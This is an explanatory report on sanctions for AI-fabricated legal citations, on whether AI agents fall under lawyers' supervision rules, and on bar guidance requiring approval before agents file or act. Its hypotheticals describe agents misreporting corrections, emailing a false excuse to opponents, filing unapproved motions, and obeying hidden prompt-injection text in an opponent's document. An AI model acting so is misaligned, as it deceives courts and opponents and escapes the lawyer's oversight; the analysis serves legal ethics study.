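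Courts can also sanction clients for their own misconduct. In LeTennier, a New York court fined the lawyer $5,000 for citing fabricated authority, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The court also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for a frivolous appeal. The client had filed several motions without the lawyer.

### Opponents and judges who miss the error

The winning side in Noland asked for its legal fees as a sanction, but the court awarded only ordinary appeal costs. It denied the fees because the winners had not alerted it to the fabricated citations and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised the problem. It also cited their failure to submit evidence of how much they had spent.

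Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* argues from this decision that a lawyer who misses an opponent's fake citations may lose the chance to recover fees. The warning is fair, but Noland does not create a duty to detect such citations. The court declined to compensate the side that missed the fake citations but did not penalise it, and the missing evidence of that side's fees might have been enough reason to deny an award.

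Lawyers who do find the errors have done better. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer who reported the fake cases got permission to claim his fees even though he represented another defendant. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals struck out a brief that contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. It found that these had harmed the opponent, who had to answer them, and ordered the lawyers responsible to pay $8,044.25 of the opponent's fees.

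Judges and arbitrators sometimes adopt fabricated authority themselves. They are not fined for it, but their decisions may be overturned or annulled. Charlotin lists Payne v. State (2026), in which the Georgia Supreme Court overturned a trial judge's order and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The entry attributes the fabricated cases to both the prosecutor and the trial judge. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities.

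### Oregon's tariff

Most courts set the amount of a sanction case by case. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Chief Judge Lagesen, 2025), Oregon's Court of Appeals instead adopted fixed penalties of $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. The lawyer, Gabriel Watson, had filed a brief that cited two fabricated cases and attributed a fabricated statement of law to a real one, so the penalty was $2,000.

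The court did not explain why the penalty for a false quotation is twice the penalty for a fake case. Possibly it is because false quotations are harder to catch. A quick search shows that a case does not exist, but someone has to open a real case to find that a quotation is not in it.

Lagesen also rejected the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the software is disordered. In her view, the software is working as designed when it produces nonexistent law. A lawyer who accepts that description can hardly call an invented case an unforeseeable malfunction.

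Judge Clarke applied the same scale of fines in Couvrette nine days later. Clarke fined Brigandi $500 for each of fifteen fake cases and $1,000 for each of eight false quotations, a total of $15,500. The briefs also contained three quotations from cases that did not exist, but Clarke did not add separate fines for those, which avoided penalising the same invention twice.

The following table also applies the tariff to other cases. Noland and Flycatcher came from outside Oregon, so their tariff figures are only for comparison. Both figures are minimums based on the first brief in each case.

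| Case | Fabricated cases | False quotations or statements of law | Amount under the tariff | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringo | 2 | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Couvrette | 15 | 8 | $15,500 | $15,500, plus $94,704.38 in fees and dismissal |
| Doiban (Oregon, 2026) | At least 15 | At least 9 | At least $16,500 | $10,000 |
| Noland | A few | 21 | At least $21,000 | $10,000 |
| Flycatcher | At least 13 | 8 | At least $14,500 | Default judgment and fees |

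In Doiban, the Oregon court reduced its tariff amount because the lawyer had explained the mistake in detail, introduced new office procedures, and responded before the court decided Ringo. A tariff makes penalties predictable, but this also weakens deterrence. Vaquill AI reports that Clarke worried a lawyer could treat $500 per fake case as an acceptable price for handing research to a chatbot. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, so he added the opponent's fees, 85% of which Brigandi had to pay.

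The amount can also determine whether a disciplinary authority learns of the case. California courts must notify the State Bar of most sanctions of $1,000 or more, and lawyers must report such sanctions themselves. The $10,000 fine in Noland was far above that threshold. In another case a judge set the sanction at $999.99, one cent below the level that triggers automatic reporting. According to Charlotin's database, the judge in Hill v. Workday (2026) chose $1,001, which is high enough to require a report.

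### After someone finds the error

Courts often react more strongly to how a lawyer responds to an error than to the error itself. In Green Building Initiative v. Peacock (2025), a federal case in Oregon, a law firm that had filed two fabricated citations promptly admitted the problem and took steps that satisfied the judge, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). In Fletcher v. Experian (2026), the Fifth Circuit imposed a $2,500 sanction and said that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received less.

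After the defendants in Couvrette pointed out the fake cases, Brigandi filed amended briefs that removed the citations but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. In one place he removed only the quotation marks around an invented passage. Judge Clarke called this an attempted "coverup".

An agent could easily make the same mistake. If a lawyer tells it to remove every citation that fails a check, it may leave the unsupported sentence in the brief. If the lawyer asks for replacements, it may find a real case for each sentence and present the result as a routine correction. In Lnu v. Blanche (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer who quietly replaces a fake case with a real one has not told the court enough. It suspended the lawyer from practice before it for six months and said the penalty was severe because of repeated failures of candour.

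Automated replies to other lawyers carry a similar risk. Feldman falsely told the lawyer who had found his errors, in an email, that he had already informed the court. The judge did not find that AI had written the email, but an agent that answers a lawyer's mail could make a similar false claim based on a note that the lawyer plans to contact the court. The lawyer would then have to explain a false statement as well as a false citation.

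### Applying these cases to agents

A person was responsible for filing the document in each of these cases, even when software had written much of it. Charlotin's database covers decisions about invented content, and Charlotin states that it does not track every use of AI in court filings. This makes it a poor place to look for an agent that files or serves something by itself. If an agent filed an accurate motion that nobody had approved, the database would probably not include the resulting decision.

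According to Vaquill AI, the Ninth Circuit held in June 2026 that the breach happens when a lawyer signs and files the paper. It therefore seldom matters who or what invented the authority. The same should be true when the lawyer has authorised an agent to fill in the signature and file the paper. Under the Kansas decision, an agent that fills in five signature blocks may make five lawyers responsible for a brief that only one of them has seen.

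Flycatcher and Noland also weaken a common argument for automated filing, that one model can write a brief and another can check it. Feldman and Mostafavi both described a process close to this, and neither court accepted it as a substitute for a lawyer's reading. The process may still reduce errors, and newer models may do it well.

Bad faith is harder to apply to agents. Suppose a lawyer's agent invents a citation in one brief out of 1,000, and the lawyer files that brief without reading it. The lawyer did not know of a high probability that the citation was false, so a New York judge who raises the matter without a motion from the opponent could struggle to show conscious avoidance. However, Failla identified another form of bad faith, claiming knowledge that one knows one lacks. A lawyer who certifies a reasonable inquiry while knowing that nobody made one fits that description, even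 if the agent is usually right.

Penalties based on fabricated text may not cover an agent's other mistakes. If an agent files a motion that the client had decided against, but every citation is correct, the fine under the Oregon tariff is $0. A judge would need another ground for sanctions, such as harm to the opponent or a false certification. The client would more likely have to bring a malpractice claim or file a disciplinary complaint.

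### What the sanctions record cannot show

Sanctions reveal only the errors that someone noticed. The opponents in Noland answered a brief that contained 21 invented quotations, apparently without realising it. In Payne, the fabricated cases made it into a trial judge's order. Nobody knows how many similar errors have gone unnoticed, and fake citations are among the easier errors to find. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that were no longer good law. A brief with these errors can look ordinary and cite only real cases, so it may harm the client without leading to a sanction.

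The record also includes some cases where AI may have played no part. Lee warns that an entry in the UK collection does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged, and often lists the tool as "implied".

The error rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI. If the total were 800,000, 800 cases would mean one detected failure per 1,000 filings, but if it were 80 million, the rate would be one per 100,000. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because Charlotin's database covers the United States better than places where court records are less accessible.

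UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests covered older products and measured their answers before any lawyer had checked them, so they give little indication of how often a current agent would put a false citation in a filed brief.

It is especially hard to tell whether sanctions deter lawyers. New cases fell by about 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026, as one would expect if fines worked. But Robert reports that Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools, and lawyers may also have become more careful because of news coverage, training or new court rules, which all arrived at about the same time.

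The evidence from Oregon is ambiguous. The Oregon Court of Appeals issued its notice after several sanctions decisions, including Ringo, and described a growing number of filings with fabricated authority. The increase does not prove that the tariff failed, because more people were using AI and many of them may never have heard of Ringo. A better test would compare similar courts with different penalties and account for how much lawyers in each used AI.

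Even a large penalty has little direct effect if the lawyer does not pay it. Six months after the December 2025 order in Couvrette, Brigandi had not paid the $15,500, and the judge ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. In July 2026 he asked the court to cancel the sanctions and said he had never used AI.

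## Whether software counts as supervised nonlawyer assistance

Courts impose sanctions after a bad filing, but the conduct rules on supervision apply while the work is still under way, and a lawyer can break them without seeing the document. Model Rule 5.1 covers supervision of other lawyers, and Model Rule 5.3 covers supervision of nonlawyers. If Rule 5.3 also covers AI agents, a firm's partners must supervise the software much as they supervise a paralegal. Otherwise, the duty has to come from another rule.

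### Who must supervise, and when a lawyer answers for someone else

The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* (2022) applies to "a nonlawyer employed or retained by or associated with a lawyer". It imposes these duties:

- Partners, and other lawyers with comparable managerial authority, must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with a lawyer's professional obligations.
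- A lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that this person's conduct is compatible with those obligations.
- A lawyer is responsible for the nonlawyer's act itself, if it would have broken the rules had a lawyer done it, when the lawyer ordered it or knowingly ratified it. A manager or direct supervisor is also responsible after learning of the act in time to avoid or reduce its consequences and failing to take reasonable remedial action.

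Rule 5.1 is nearly identical, but covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers. Neither rule specifies how many checks amount to "reasonable efforts". According to the comments in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-505.1. Responsibilities of a partner or supervisory lawyer*, what is reasonable depends on the firm. Informal supervision and periodic review are usually enough for a small firm of experienced lawyers, while a large firm may need more elaborate measures. Every firm needs procedures for identifying deadlines, and partners may not assume that their colleagues will always follow the rules.

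A comment in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Rule 5.3* (2021) requires lawyers to give nonlawyers appropriate instruction and supervision on the ethical aspects of their work. The lawyer should allow for the fact that nonlawyers "do not have legal training and are not subject to professional discipline".

A lawyer can breach the first two duties without knowing that anyone did anything wrong. *Good Help* (Fucile, 2024) describes In re Trejo (2008), in which an assistant used a Washington lawyer's client trust account for a cheque fraud. The lawyer knew nothing about the fraud, but the state's Supreme Court disciplined him because he had handed over the bookkeeping completely. In re VanDerbeek (2004) concerns the third duty. A lawyer learned that her office manager was overbilling clients, did nothing to correct it, and lost her licence.

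### From "assistants" to "assistance"

The title of Rule 5.3 referred to nonlawyer "assistants" when the ABA adopted the rule in 1983. In 2012 the ABA changed the word to "assistance" to reinforce that the rule covers independent contractors as well as employees, according to Fucile. The ABA Journal account of the vote, *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*, reports that the revisions on outsourcing changed the comments but not the rules.

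The change made only a limited difference to outside services. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* recounts that the ABA had already concluded in 2008 that lawyers answer for outsourced work as if the provider belonged to their own firm. The 2012 comments added factors that lawyers must consider, including the provider's education, experience and reputation, the kind of service, and the terms that protect client information. They also added examples of outside help, such as "using an Internet-based service to store client information".

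Some lawyers objected to that example. The blog MyShingle (2011) argued against supervising passive cloud services as if they were human providers, since lawyers had long relied on banks and telephones. The objection is weaker for an agent, which may send what it receives to someone else instead of only storing it.

The storage example is the best support in the comments for treating software as nonlawyer assistance, but the support is limited. The comment describes ways to use "nonlawyers outside the firm", and the nonlawyer is presumably the storage company, not its servers. The rule itself also refers to a "person".

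### How bar bodies have read the rules since 2024

ABA Formal Opinion 512, the usual starting point, applies Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to the people who use generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on permitted uses, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that lawyers and staff meet their professional obligations when using the tools. For vendors, the opinion draws on the ABA's earlier advice about outsourcing, such as checking their credentials and security. It does not settle whether the software is itself a nonlawyer whom someone must supervise.

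Florida's bar had come closer to that view in January 2024. Its Ethics Opinion 24-1 acknowledged that the state's rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but found many of the same standards useful as guidance for generative AI.

The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025), Advisory Opinion 2025-05, concludes that Rule 5.3 does not apply directly to software. According to a footnote, the rule refers to human nonlawyers, including vendors. The duties of competence and confidentiality govern purely technological "virtual assistants", at least until the rule or its comments are amended. The opinion's two main supervision requirements are that supervisors train lawyers and staff to use AI properly and that lawyers who work with vendors evaluate the contractual and technical safeguards in each product.

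Washington never adopted the word "assistance", but the committee read the ABA's version the same way. The committee included agentic AI in its definition of the technology, so it did not overlook agents. The bar's governing board did not individually approve the opinion.

One of the opinion's examples shows how much of a lawyer's duty to supervise remains even if software is not a nonlawyer. Anne, a senior partner, gives her firm a new research tool with only a short email of instructions. Gabe, a colleague, puts the tool's output into a motion without checking it properly. Anne glances at the motion and files it, and the judge finds that it misquotes several key cases. Whether or not the tool counts as her assistant, Anne has failed to train Gabe, set a clear policy or review the motion adequately.

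Oregon reached a similar result for agents that deal with prospective clients. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), Formal Opinion 2026-208 applies Rule 5.3 to the service provider, without treating the agent as an "assistant". The lawyer can then question the provider, but this approach works less well if the firm built the agent itself.

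Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 also covers agentic tools, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* lists supervision among several existing duties that apply to AI, and the bar says the technology creates no new ones.

Some lawyers take the opposite view from Washington's. In *Nonlawyer Assistants*, the law firm Joseph, Hollander & Craft sees little doubt that an AI program serving clients would count as a nonlawyer assistant, though it questions how a firm could train one. *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy* also discusses agents under the heading of nonlawyer assistance and uses the phrase "Digital Associate".

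### California's proposals

In August 2025, the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider moving principles from its AI guidance into the conduct rules and issuing further guidance on agents. The bar's ethics committee, COPRAC, approved a first set of drafts in March 2026. It proposed changes to the comments on six rules instead of a separate rule on AI.

The draft comment to rule 5.3 requires lawyers to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants on all ethical aspects of their work, including their use of technology such as AI. The assistant in this comment is a human who uses software. The comment also directs lawyers to consider that nonlawyers "might not have legal training" (quoted in Backer, 2026). Backer called the additions fairly conservative. The draft comment to rule 5.1 requires managers to make reasonable efforts to establish procedures governing the use of AI.

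The committee addressed agents in the bar's practical guidance. Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use* (2026) reports that the new version replaces the 2023 text and covers both generative and agentic AI. The guidance bases the lawyer's duty to supervise software on competence, not on rule 5.3. California's position is therefore much the same as Washington's, but its guidance on agents is not independently binding.

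Stephens (2026), who works for the legal services company Steno, criticises this choice in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*. He points out that the drafts never mention agentic AI, even though the court had asked about it. He argues that rules 5.1 and 5.3 suit human subordinates, and asks who supervises an agent that works overnight and what adequate supervision means for software that is faster than any person.

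The comments to Rule 5.1 partly answer the first question. Whether a lawyer has supervisory authority is a question of fact, and the partner in charge of a matter ordinarily has it. That identifies a supervisor for an agent working on one lawsuit, but is less helpful for an agent that monitors the dockets of 400 lawsuits for a whole firm, since no single partner is in charge of them all.

Stephens also objects to a draft comment on competence that says a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" regarding any output used for a client. He argues that the agent saves no time if the lawyer must check every intermediate step, but that checking only the final product may miss errors made in earlier steps. The committee had already changed this comment before his article appeared in July. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the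 Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises the June version, lawyers must exercise professional judgment over all aspects of their use of technology. The summary mentions verification only for legal authorities. His objection about supervision still applies, because the committee left the drafts on rules 5.1 and 5.3 unchanged.

Supporters of the committee's approach want the rules to outlast particular products. In *Supplemental COPRAC AI Public Comment*, Morris (2026) prefers this approach to a separate rule built around a "transient definition" of a technology. LawSites (2026) argues that the drafts already cover agents implicitly, because the duties of verification and supervision apply directly to a lawyer who lets an agent research and draft a brief with little oversight.

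Both sides have a point. A rule that defined agents by their 2026 features could soon be out of date, but the committee could add one sentence to the comment to rule 5.3 stating whether "nonlawyer" includes software, without defining any product. Because the committee has not addressed the question, lawyers have to work out the answer from a comment about people and a guidance document about competence.

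The drafts were still proposals when the second comment period closed on 6 August 2026, and they will take effect only if the California Supreme Court adopts them. Other states are following the subject, including Colorado, whose Supreme Court (2026) put a report about other states' AI amendments on its rules committee's agenda in July.

### Comparing an agent with a paralegal

Law firms know how to supervise paralegals, so the comparison is attractive. It works better for some parts of the job than for others.

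Training is one of the harder parts. In Richards v. Jain (2001), another case that Fucile describes, lawyers failed to tell a paralegal what to do if he found the opponent's privileged communications. He viewed 972 privileged emails and moved them into the firm's database, and the court disqualified the firm. One conversation might have prevented this, because a paralegal who understands why privilege matters can apply the lesson to an unfamiliar document. A firm can give an agent the same instruction in writing but has to test whether the agent follows it. The usual reason for supervising nonlawyers is that they lack legal training, which fits an agent poorly because the agent may know more law than the paralegal.

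Unlike an agent, a paralegal can lose a job, face a lawsuit or testify under oath about what happened. This difference in accountability matters less under Rule 5.3, which already applies to helpers who are not subject to professional discipline and places the duty on the lawyer. An agent's log, if the firm keeps it, may also be a better record than a paralegal's memory.

An agent's speed affects how the rule works. An agent that sends an email every 20 seconds from 11 p.m. until 6 a.m. will have sent 1,260 before anyone arrives at the office. A paralegal who wrote one every ten minutes would have sent 42. A supervisor is responsible for failing to act only if they learned of the conduct while the harm could still be avoided or reduced. With an agent, it may be too late for either by the time the supervisor finds out. Most of the supervision therefore has to happen before the agent starts,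 by setting its permissions and limits.

A tired paralegal may miscalculate one deadline in 50, while an agent that has the wrong rule for appeals may miscalculate all 50. Because the agent's error is consistent, it is easier to find by testing and easier to correct everywhere at once, but it does far more damage if nobody finds it. The agent's behaviour may also change when its supplier updates the model. The Washington committee recognised a version of this problem when it advised lawyers to review their vendors again at appropriate intervals.

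Paralegals are probably most useful as a safeguard when an instruction is odd. If a lawyer writes "File the dismissal in Ortiz" but means a different case with a similar name, a paralegal who spent the afternoon preparing witnesses for the Ortiz trial would call the lawyer. An agent might ask too, but the firm cannot count on that unless it has tested the agent on such cases. An agent can also mistake a stranger's words for an instruction. For example, some agents may comply if an opponent's document contains hidden text telling any AI reader to forward the settlement file, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. A paralegal who found that text would show it to the lawyer.

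The best argument for treating an agent like a nonlawyer assistant is that Rule 5.3 was meant to protect clients when lawyers delegate work to unlicensed helpers they cannot watch at every step. An agent fits that description. The rule also covers the partners who choose the firm's systems, and it lets the method of supervision vary with the circumstances. O'Grady and O'Grady (2025), in *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, observe that the difference between a tool and an autonomous agent can be little more than "the ability to hit send". A firm that grants this ability gives the software part of a paralegal's job, so it seems reasonable to expect the firm to supervise the software at least as closely as it would a paralegal.

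O'Grady and O'Grady also suggest that agents could supervise people. They give the example of an immigration lawyer who forgot to send documents needed before an asylum hearing. An agent following the whole case could have reminded the lawyer in time. The proposal is untested, but there is evidence that law offices make many such mistakes. According to Fucile, the ABA has consistently classed about 20% to 25% of malpractice claims as administrative errors, a category that includes missed deadlines.

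The best argument against the analogy is that it encourages lawyers to rely too much on an agent's past performance. A lawyer reasonably checks a paralegal less after two years of good work, because the same person with the same habits comes in the next day. A good record is weaker evidence about an agent when the supplier may have replaced its model or the task is of a kind it has never done. The analogy could also let lawyers avoid responsibility for what an agent does. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer who did not order, ratify or know about a helper's act is not responsible for the act itself. That limit makes less sense for software the lawyer configured than for a person who makes their own choices.

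The second argument fits the wording of the rule better, and Washington's reading is probably correct as the text stands, but the first argument better reflects what clients need. The choice between them matters less than the debate suggests. For example, a lawyer might tell an agent to get more time to answer discovery requests, and the agent might falsely tell the other side by email that the lawyer is in hospital.

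| What the lawyer did | If the agent is a nonlawyer under Rule 5.3 | If the agent is a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to invent an excuse | Responsible for ordering the lie | Responsible for the lie as the lawyer's own |
| Read the email next morning and kept the extension | Responsible for ratifying the lie and failing to correct it | Probably responsible for dishonesty, since the lawyer now knows |
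| Never read it, after careful testing and with sensible limits | Probably not responsible | Probably not responsible |
| Never read it, and never tested the agent | Responsible for poor supervision | Responsible for incompetent use of technology |
| Bought the system for the firm and set no policy | In breach of the managers' duty under Rule 5.3 | Probably in breach of the managers' duty under Rule 5.1 |

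The lawyer faces a similar result in each row, though the reasoning differs. The disciplinary authority would mostly examine how the lawyer set up the agent and what the lawyer did after learning of the lie.

### Two firms whose supervision failed

Two recent decisions concern lawyers supervising other lawyers, which should be easier than supervising software. In Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority (2025), an Illinois judge sanctioned a firm of roughly 440 lawyers $50,000 and an individual lawyer $10,000. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that a partner with eleven years of experience used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent cases, although she had published an article on the dangers of using AI without verification.

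The firm had once required its IT department and leadership to approve any use of AI in a brief. By the time of this brief, its policy required only that lawyers "meticulously review" the output. The partner knew that other partners would review her work, and they did. But lead counsel did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. Each lawyer could therefore assume that someone else had checked them, and the policy did not assign the task to a named person.

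Lead counsel stressed that only one of the brief's 58 cited cases was false. The other side then identified fourteen places where cited cases did not support the brief, including invented quotations and holdings. The judge treated the lawyers' later conduct, including their misrepresentations about the extent of the problem, as the most serious issue. A policy requiring meticulous review, or a written instruction for an agent to check every citation carefully, is weak evidence of "measures giving reasonable assurance" if nobody can show that the review took place.

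The New York decision is *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (Justice Kevins, 2026), a dispute over a house that collapsed during construction. Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, admitted to the bar in September 2024, wrote a brief that cited two nonexistent cases and copied long passages from another lawyer's brief. Her supervisor, Thomas Fleming, told the court that at his level of review he had seen no sign of plagiarism or improper reliance on AI.

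Fleming also testified that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", although he thought the firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw. Justice Kevins held that he could not adequately supervise an associate's use of a tool he did not understand. She found that he and the firm had breached Rule 5.1, both in supervising the brief and in revising a later letter to the court that did not candidly admit the errors. Kiousenterlis and Fleming each had to pay $1,000, and the firm had to pay $8,000 of the opponent's legal costs. The judge did not refer anyone for discipline.

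Kiousenterlis denied using AI and said she had copied the brief from Westlaw without checking it. The judge doubted this but did not need to decide whether it was true. If it was, Fleming's ignorance of AI did not cause the failure, and the firm's AI policy would not have prevented it, because the handbook did not cover copying from other people's briefs. Looking up the two cases would have exposed the problem whether or not she had used AI.

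New York's version of Rule 5.1 is also stricter than the Model Rule. It applies to firms as well as individuals, and it makes supervisors responsible for misconduct they should have known about. A New York lawyer who avoids looking at an associate's work is therefore less protected than under the Model Rule.

A lawyer sometimes has to supervise both a person and the software that person uses. In Mezu v. Mezu (Maryland, 2025), which is listed in a chart attached to the Cassata decision, a lawyer left both the work and its verification to a nonlawyer clerk. The clerk used ChatGPT and other services without understanding that this meant using AI. The lawyer admitted that he did not typically read the cases he cited, and the court referred him to the disciplinary authority. California's draft comment to rule 5.3 directly addresses this situation.

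### Supporting and conducting litigation in England

English law also allows only authorised people to conduct litigation. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, it is an offence to carry on reserved activities, such as starting and pursuing court proceedings, without being entitled to. Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys (2025) concerned how much of this work a firm may leave to unauthorised staff.

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys used another firm, Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors, to pursue two former clients for unpaid fees. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers' head of commercial litigation, handled the claim, though he was not authorised to conduct litigation. Mr Justice Sheldon held that working for an authorised firm did not give him that authorisation. Unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting a case, but they could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision.

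The decision worried firms where paralegals and legal executives ran cases day to day. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives appealed, and in March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision on this point. It held that an unauthorised person may carry out tasks within the conduct of litigation on behalf of an authorised individual, provided the authorised individual keeps responsibility for the work and properly directs and supervises it. The authorised individual is then the one conducting the litigation.

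The two judgments would lead to different results for an agent. Suppose a solicitor uses an agent to recover 500 small debts a month, and the agent prepares each claim, starts it at court and asks for judgment if the debtor does not respond. Under Sheldon's approach, this would be hard to describe as mere support. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, the solicitor may delegate the tasks but must stay in control of the litigation. A solicitor would have a reasonable case for having done so if they chose the criteria for suing, examined claims and could stop the agent, but not if they only supplied a login and read a monthly total.

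Both courts were considering human staff, so it is uncertain whether a solicitor can delegate to software on the same terms. Inadequate supervision may also have more serious consequences in England than under Rule 5.3. It exposes an American lawyer to discipline, but in England it can also call into question whether anyone was lawfully conducting the case.

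## Acts that need a lawyer's approval before an agent takes them

A lawyer can supervise an agent without approving every act in advance. A solicitor who sets the criteria for 500 debt claims a month and examines some of them is supervising the agent that files them, even though most of the claims reach the court before any lawyer has seen them. Since 2025, however, several bar bodies have named acts that an agent must not take until a person has approved them.

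An act requires approval if a rule, an order or a firm's policy forbids the agent to take it until someone with authority has said yes. The approval must cover what the agent actually does. If a lawyer approves the seventh draft of a motion and the agent files the eighth, nobody has approved that filing. Silence does not count as approval. An agent that writes "I will file this at 5 p.m. unless you object" gives the lawyer a chance to stop it, but will still file if the lawyer never sees the message.

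General supervision is broader than prior approval. It includes choosing the agent, training the staff who use it, setting its permissions and monitoring its results. It also includes checking the agent's acts afterwards, for example by reading its log every Friday. Checking afterwards works for acts that a lawyer can easily correct, such as a calendar entry for a hearing three months away, but does little about a settlement the agent has already accepted. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that once AI can act, lawyers have to control what it may do as well as check what it wrote.

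A ban is stricter than an approval requirement because the lawyer has to perform the act personally rather than approve the agent doing it. For example, a bar body might ban agents from conducting depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. Each question depends on the last answer, so a lawyer can't approve the whole examination in advance.

### California's limits on filing

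The California Supreme Court prompted the most specific of these texts. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026) reproduces the court's letter of 22 August 2025 to the State Bar. In it, the court directed the bar to consider further guidance on agents, which the court described as programs that can "iteratively work toward a defined goal" with little or no human intervention. The court did not mention filing or approval in the letter. The bar's working group watched live demonstrations of agents and wrote the limits itself. The court had asked about comments to the conduct rules, but the limits went into the bar's practical guidance.

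The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires a lawyer to review and approve every document before it goes to a court. It also prohibits lawyers from letting AI systems "autonomously file documents", communicate with the court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf. Under these provisions, an agent may still operate the e-filing portal once a lawyer has reviewed and approved the document. Mohebbi and Brewer describe the review requirement as a direct response to hallucinations and to agents that file by themselves.

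The limit on representations is harder to interpret. It appears among the duties of candour to a court, so it may cover only statements to judges and their staff. Read literally, it also requires approval before an agent tells an opponent that the lawyer agrees to a new date. A cautious lawyer would follow the broader reading, because the guidance separately bars agents from acting "in a representative capacity" without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer.

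These limits apply to junior lawyers even when a supervisor tells them to use an agent. They must judge for themselves whether that use is consistent with their own duties. If a partner tells an associate to "just let the agent file it", the associate should read the document first or refuse.

### Comparing the texts act by act

Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01 is less specific about filing but covers more kinds of action. The Alabama State Bar advises lawyers not to use agents on client matters without a "documented human review checkpoint before any action". It also advises them to define in writing which tasks an agent may do on its own, and to audit the agent's logs regularly.

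These pieces of advice are hard to reconcile if taken literally, because an agent that stops before every action does nothing autonomously. They probably mean that the checkpoint comes before anything that affects the client's position or leaves the office, while the written list covers internal work such as sorting documents. The opinion's example of a hazardous agent fits this reading. The agent detects a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client, enters the deadline in the calendar and updates the case system, all without a lawyer. Only the email leaves the office, but a wrong deadline could do more harm.

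The opinion also reprints ten rules that Steven Cordero proposed for legal agents in 2025, which include accepting instructions only from the lawyer and never impersonating a human. None requires the agent to get approval before it files or sends something, and the tenth encourages it to "act proactively". The Alabama State Bar notes Cordero's warning that built-in principles cannot ensure compliance. A firm that wants its agent to stop for approval therefore has to set up that safeguard itself.

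According to *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026), a proposed advisory opinion in Florida would entirely prohibit agents from taking depositions, negotiating claims or doing anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on it in the week of 7 December 2026. If the committee approves the proposal, the board of governors will probably hold the final vote in the spring.

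The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover automated systems, nonlawyers and vendors together in Guideline 9D, with a separate Guideline 9E for "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The association's House of Delegates approved them on 31 October. Its aims include ensuring that "legal decisions are in human hands", according to Katz's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (2026). Grouping automated systems with nonlawyers puts New York closer to the Alabama State Bar, which says AI is best understood as a nonlawyer assistant, than to Washington's committee, which rejected that reading of Rule 5.3.

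The following table compares the limits in California and Alabama with those in Florida's proposal and in Oregon's opinion on client intake.

| Act | California guidance | Alabama opinion | Florida proposal or Oregon opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | A lawyer reviews and approves each document | A human review checkpoint before the agent acts | Florida: barred if it calls for a lawyer's own judgment |
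| Writing to the court | No autonomous communication | The same checkpoint, and a lawyer verifies factual and legal assertions | Florida: the same test |
| Advising a client | No advice without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer | No unsupervised advice; a lawyer reviews messages before they go out | Florida: tell clients when they are communicating with AI |
| Sending client data out | Appropriate safeguards and human review | Adequate safeguards, or the client's informed consent | Florida: warn clients that their own AI chats may not be privileged |
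| Negotiating | Only the general limits on representing a client | Never delegate it | Florida: never |
| Taking a deposition | The same general limits | Probably barred as legal judgment | Florida: never |
| Client intake | Allowed within the limits on advice and data | No unsupervised legal advice from a website chatbot | Oregon: allowed, with monitoring |

California requires a lawyer's approval for filing, while Alabama's checkpoint refers only to "human" review. A paralegal could arguably perform that review, but the Alabama opinion elsewhere advises firms never to let nonlawyer staff submit AI-generated work without a lawyer's review. So in practice, the two states expect much the same for a brief that an agent drafted. They may differ when a lawyer wrote the brief and a paralegal only confirms that the agent is about to upload the right file.

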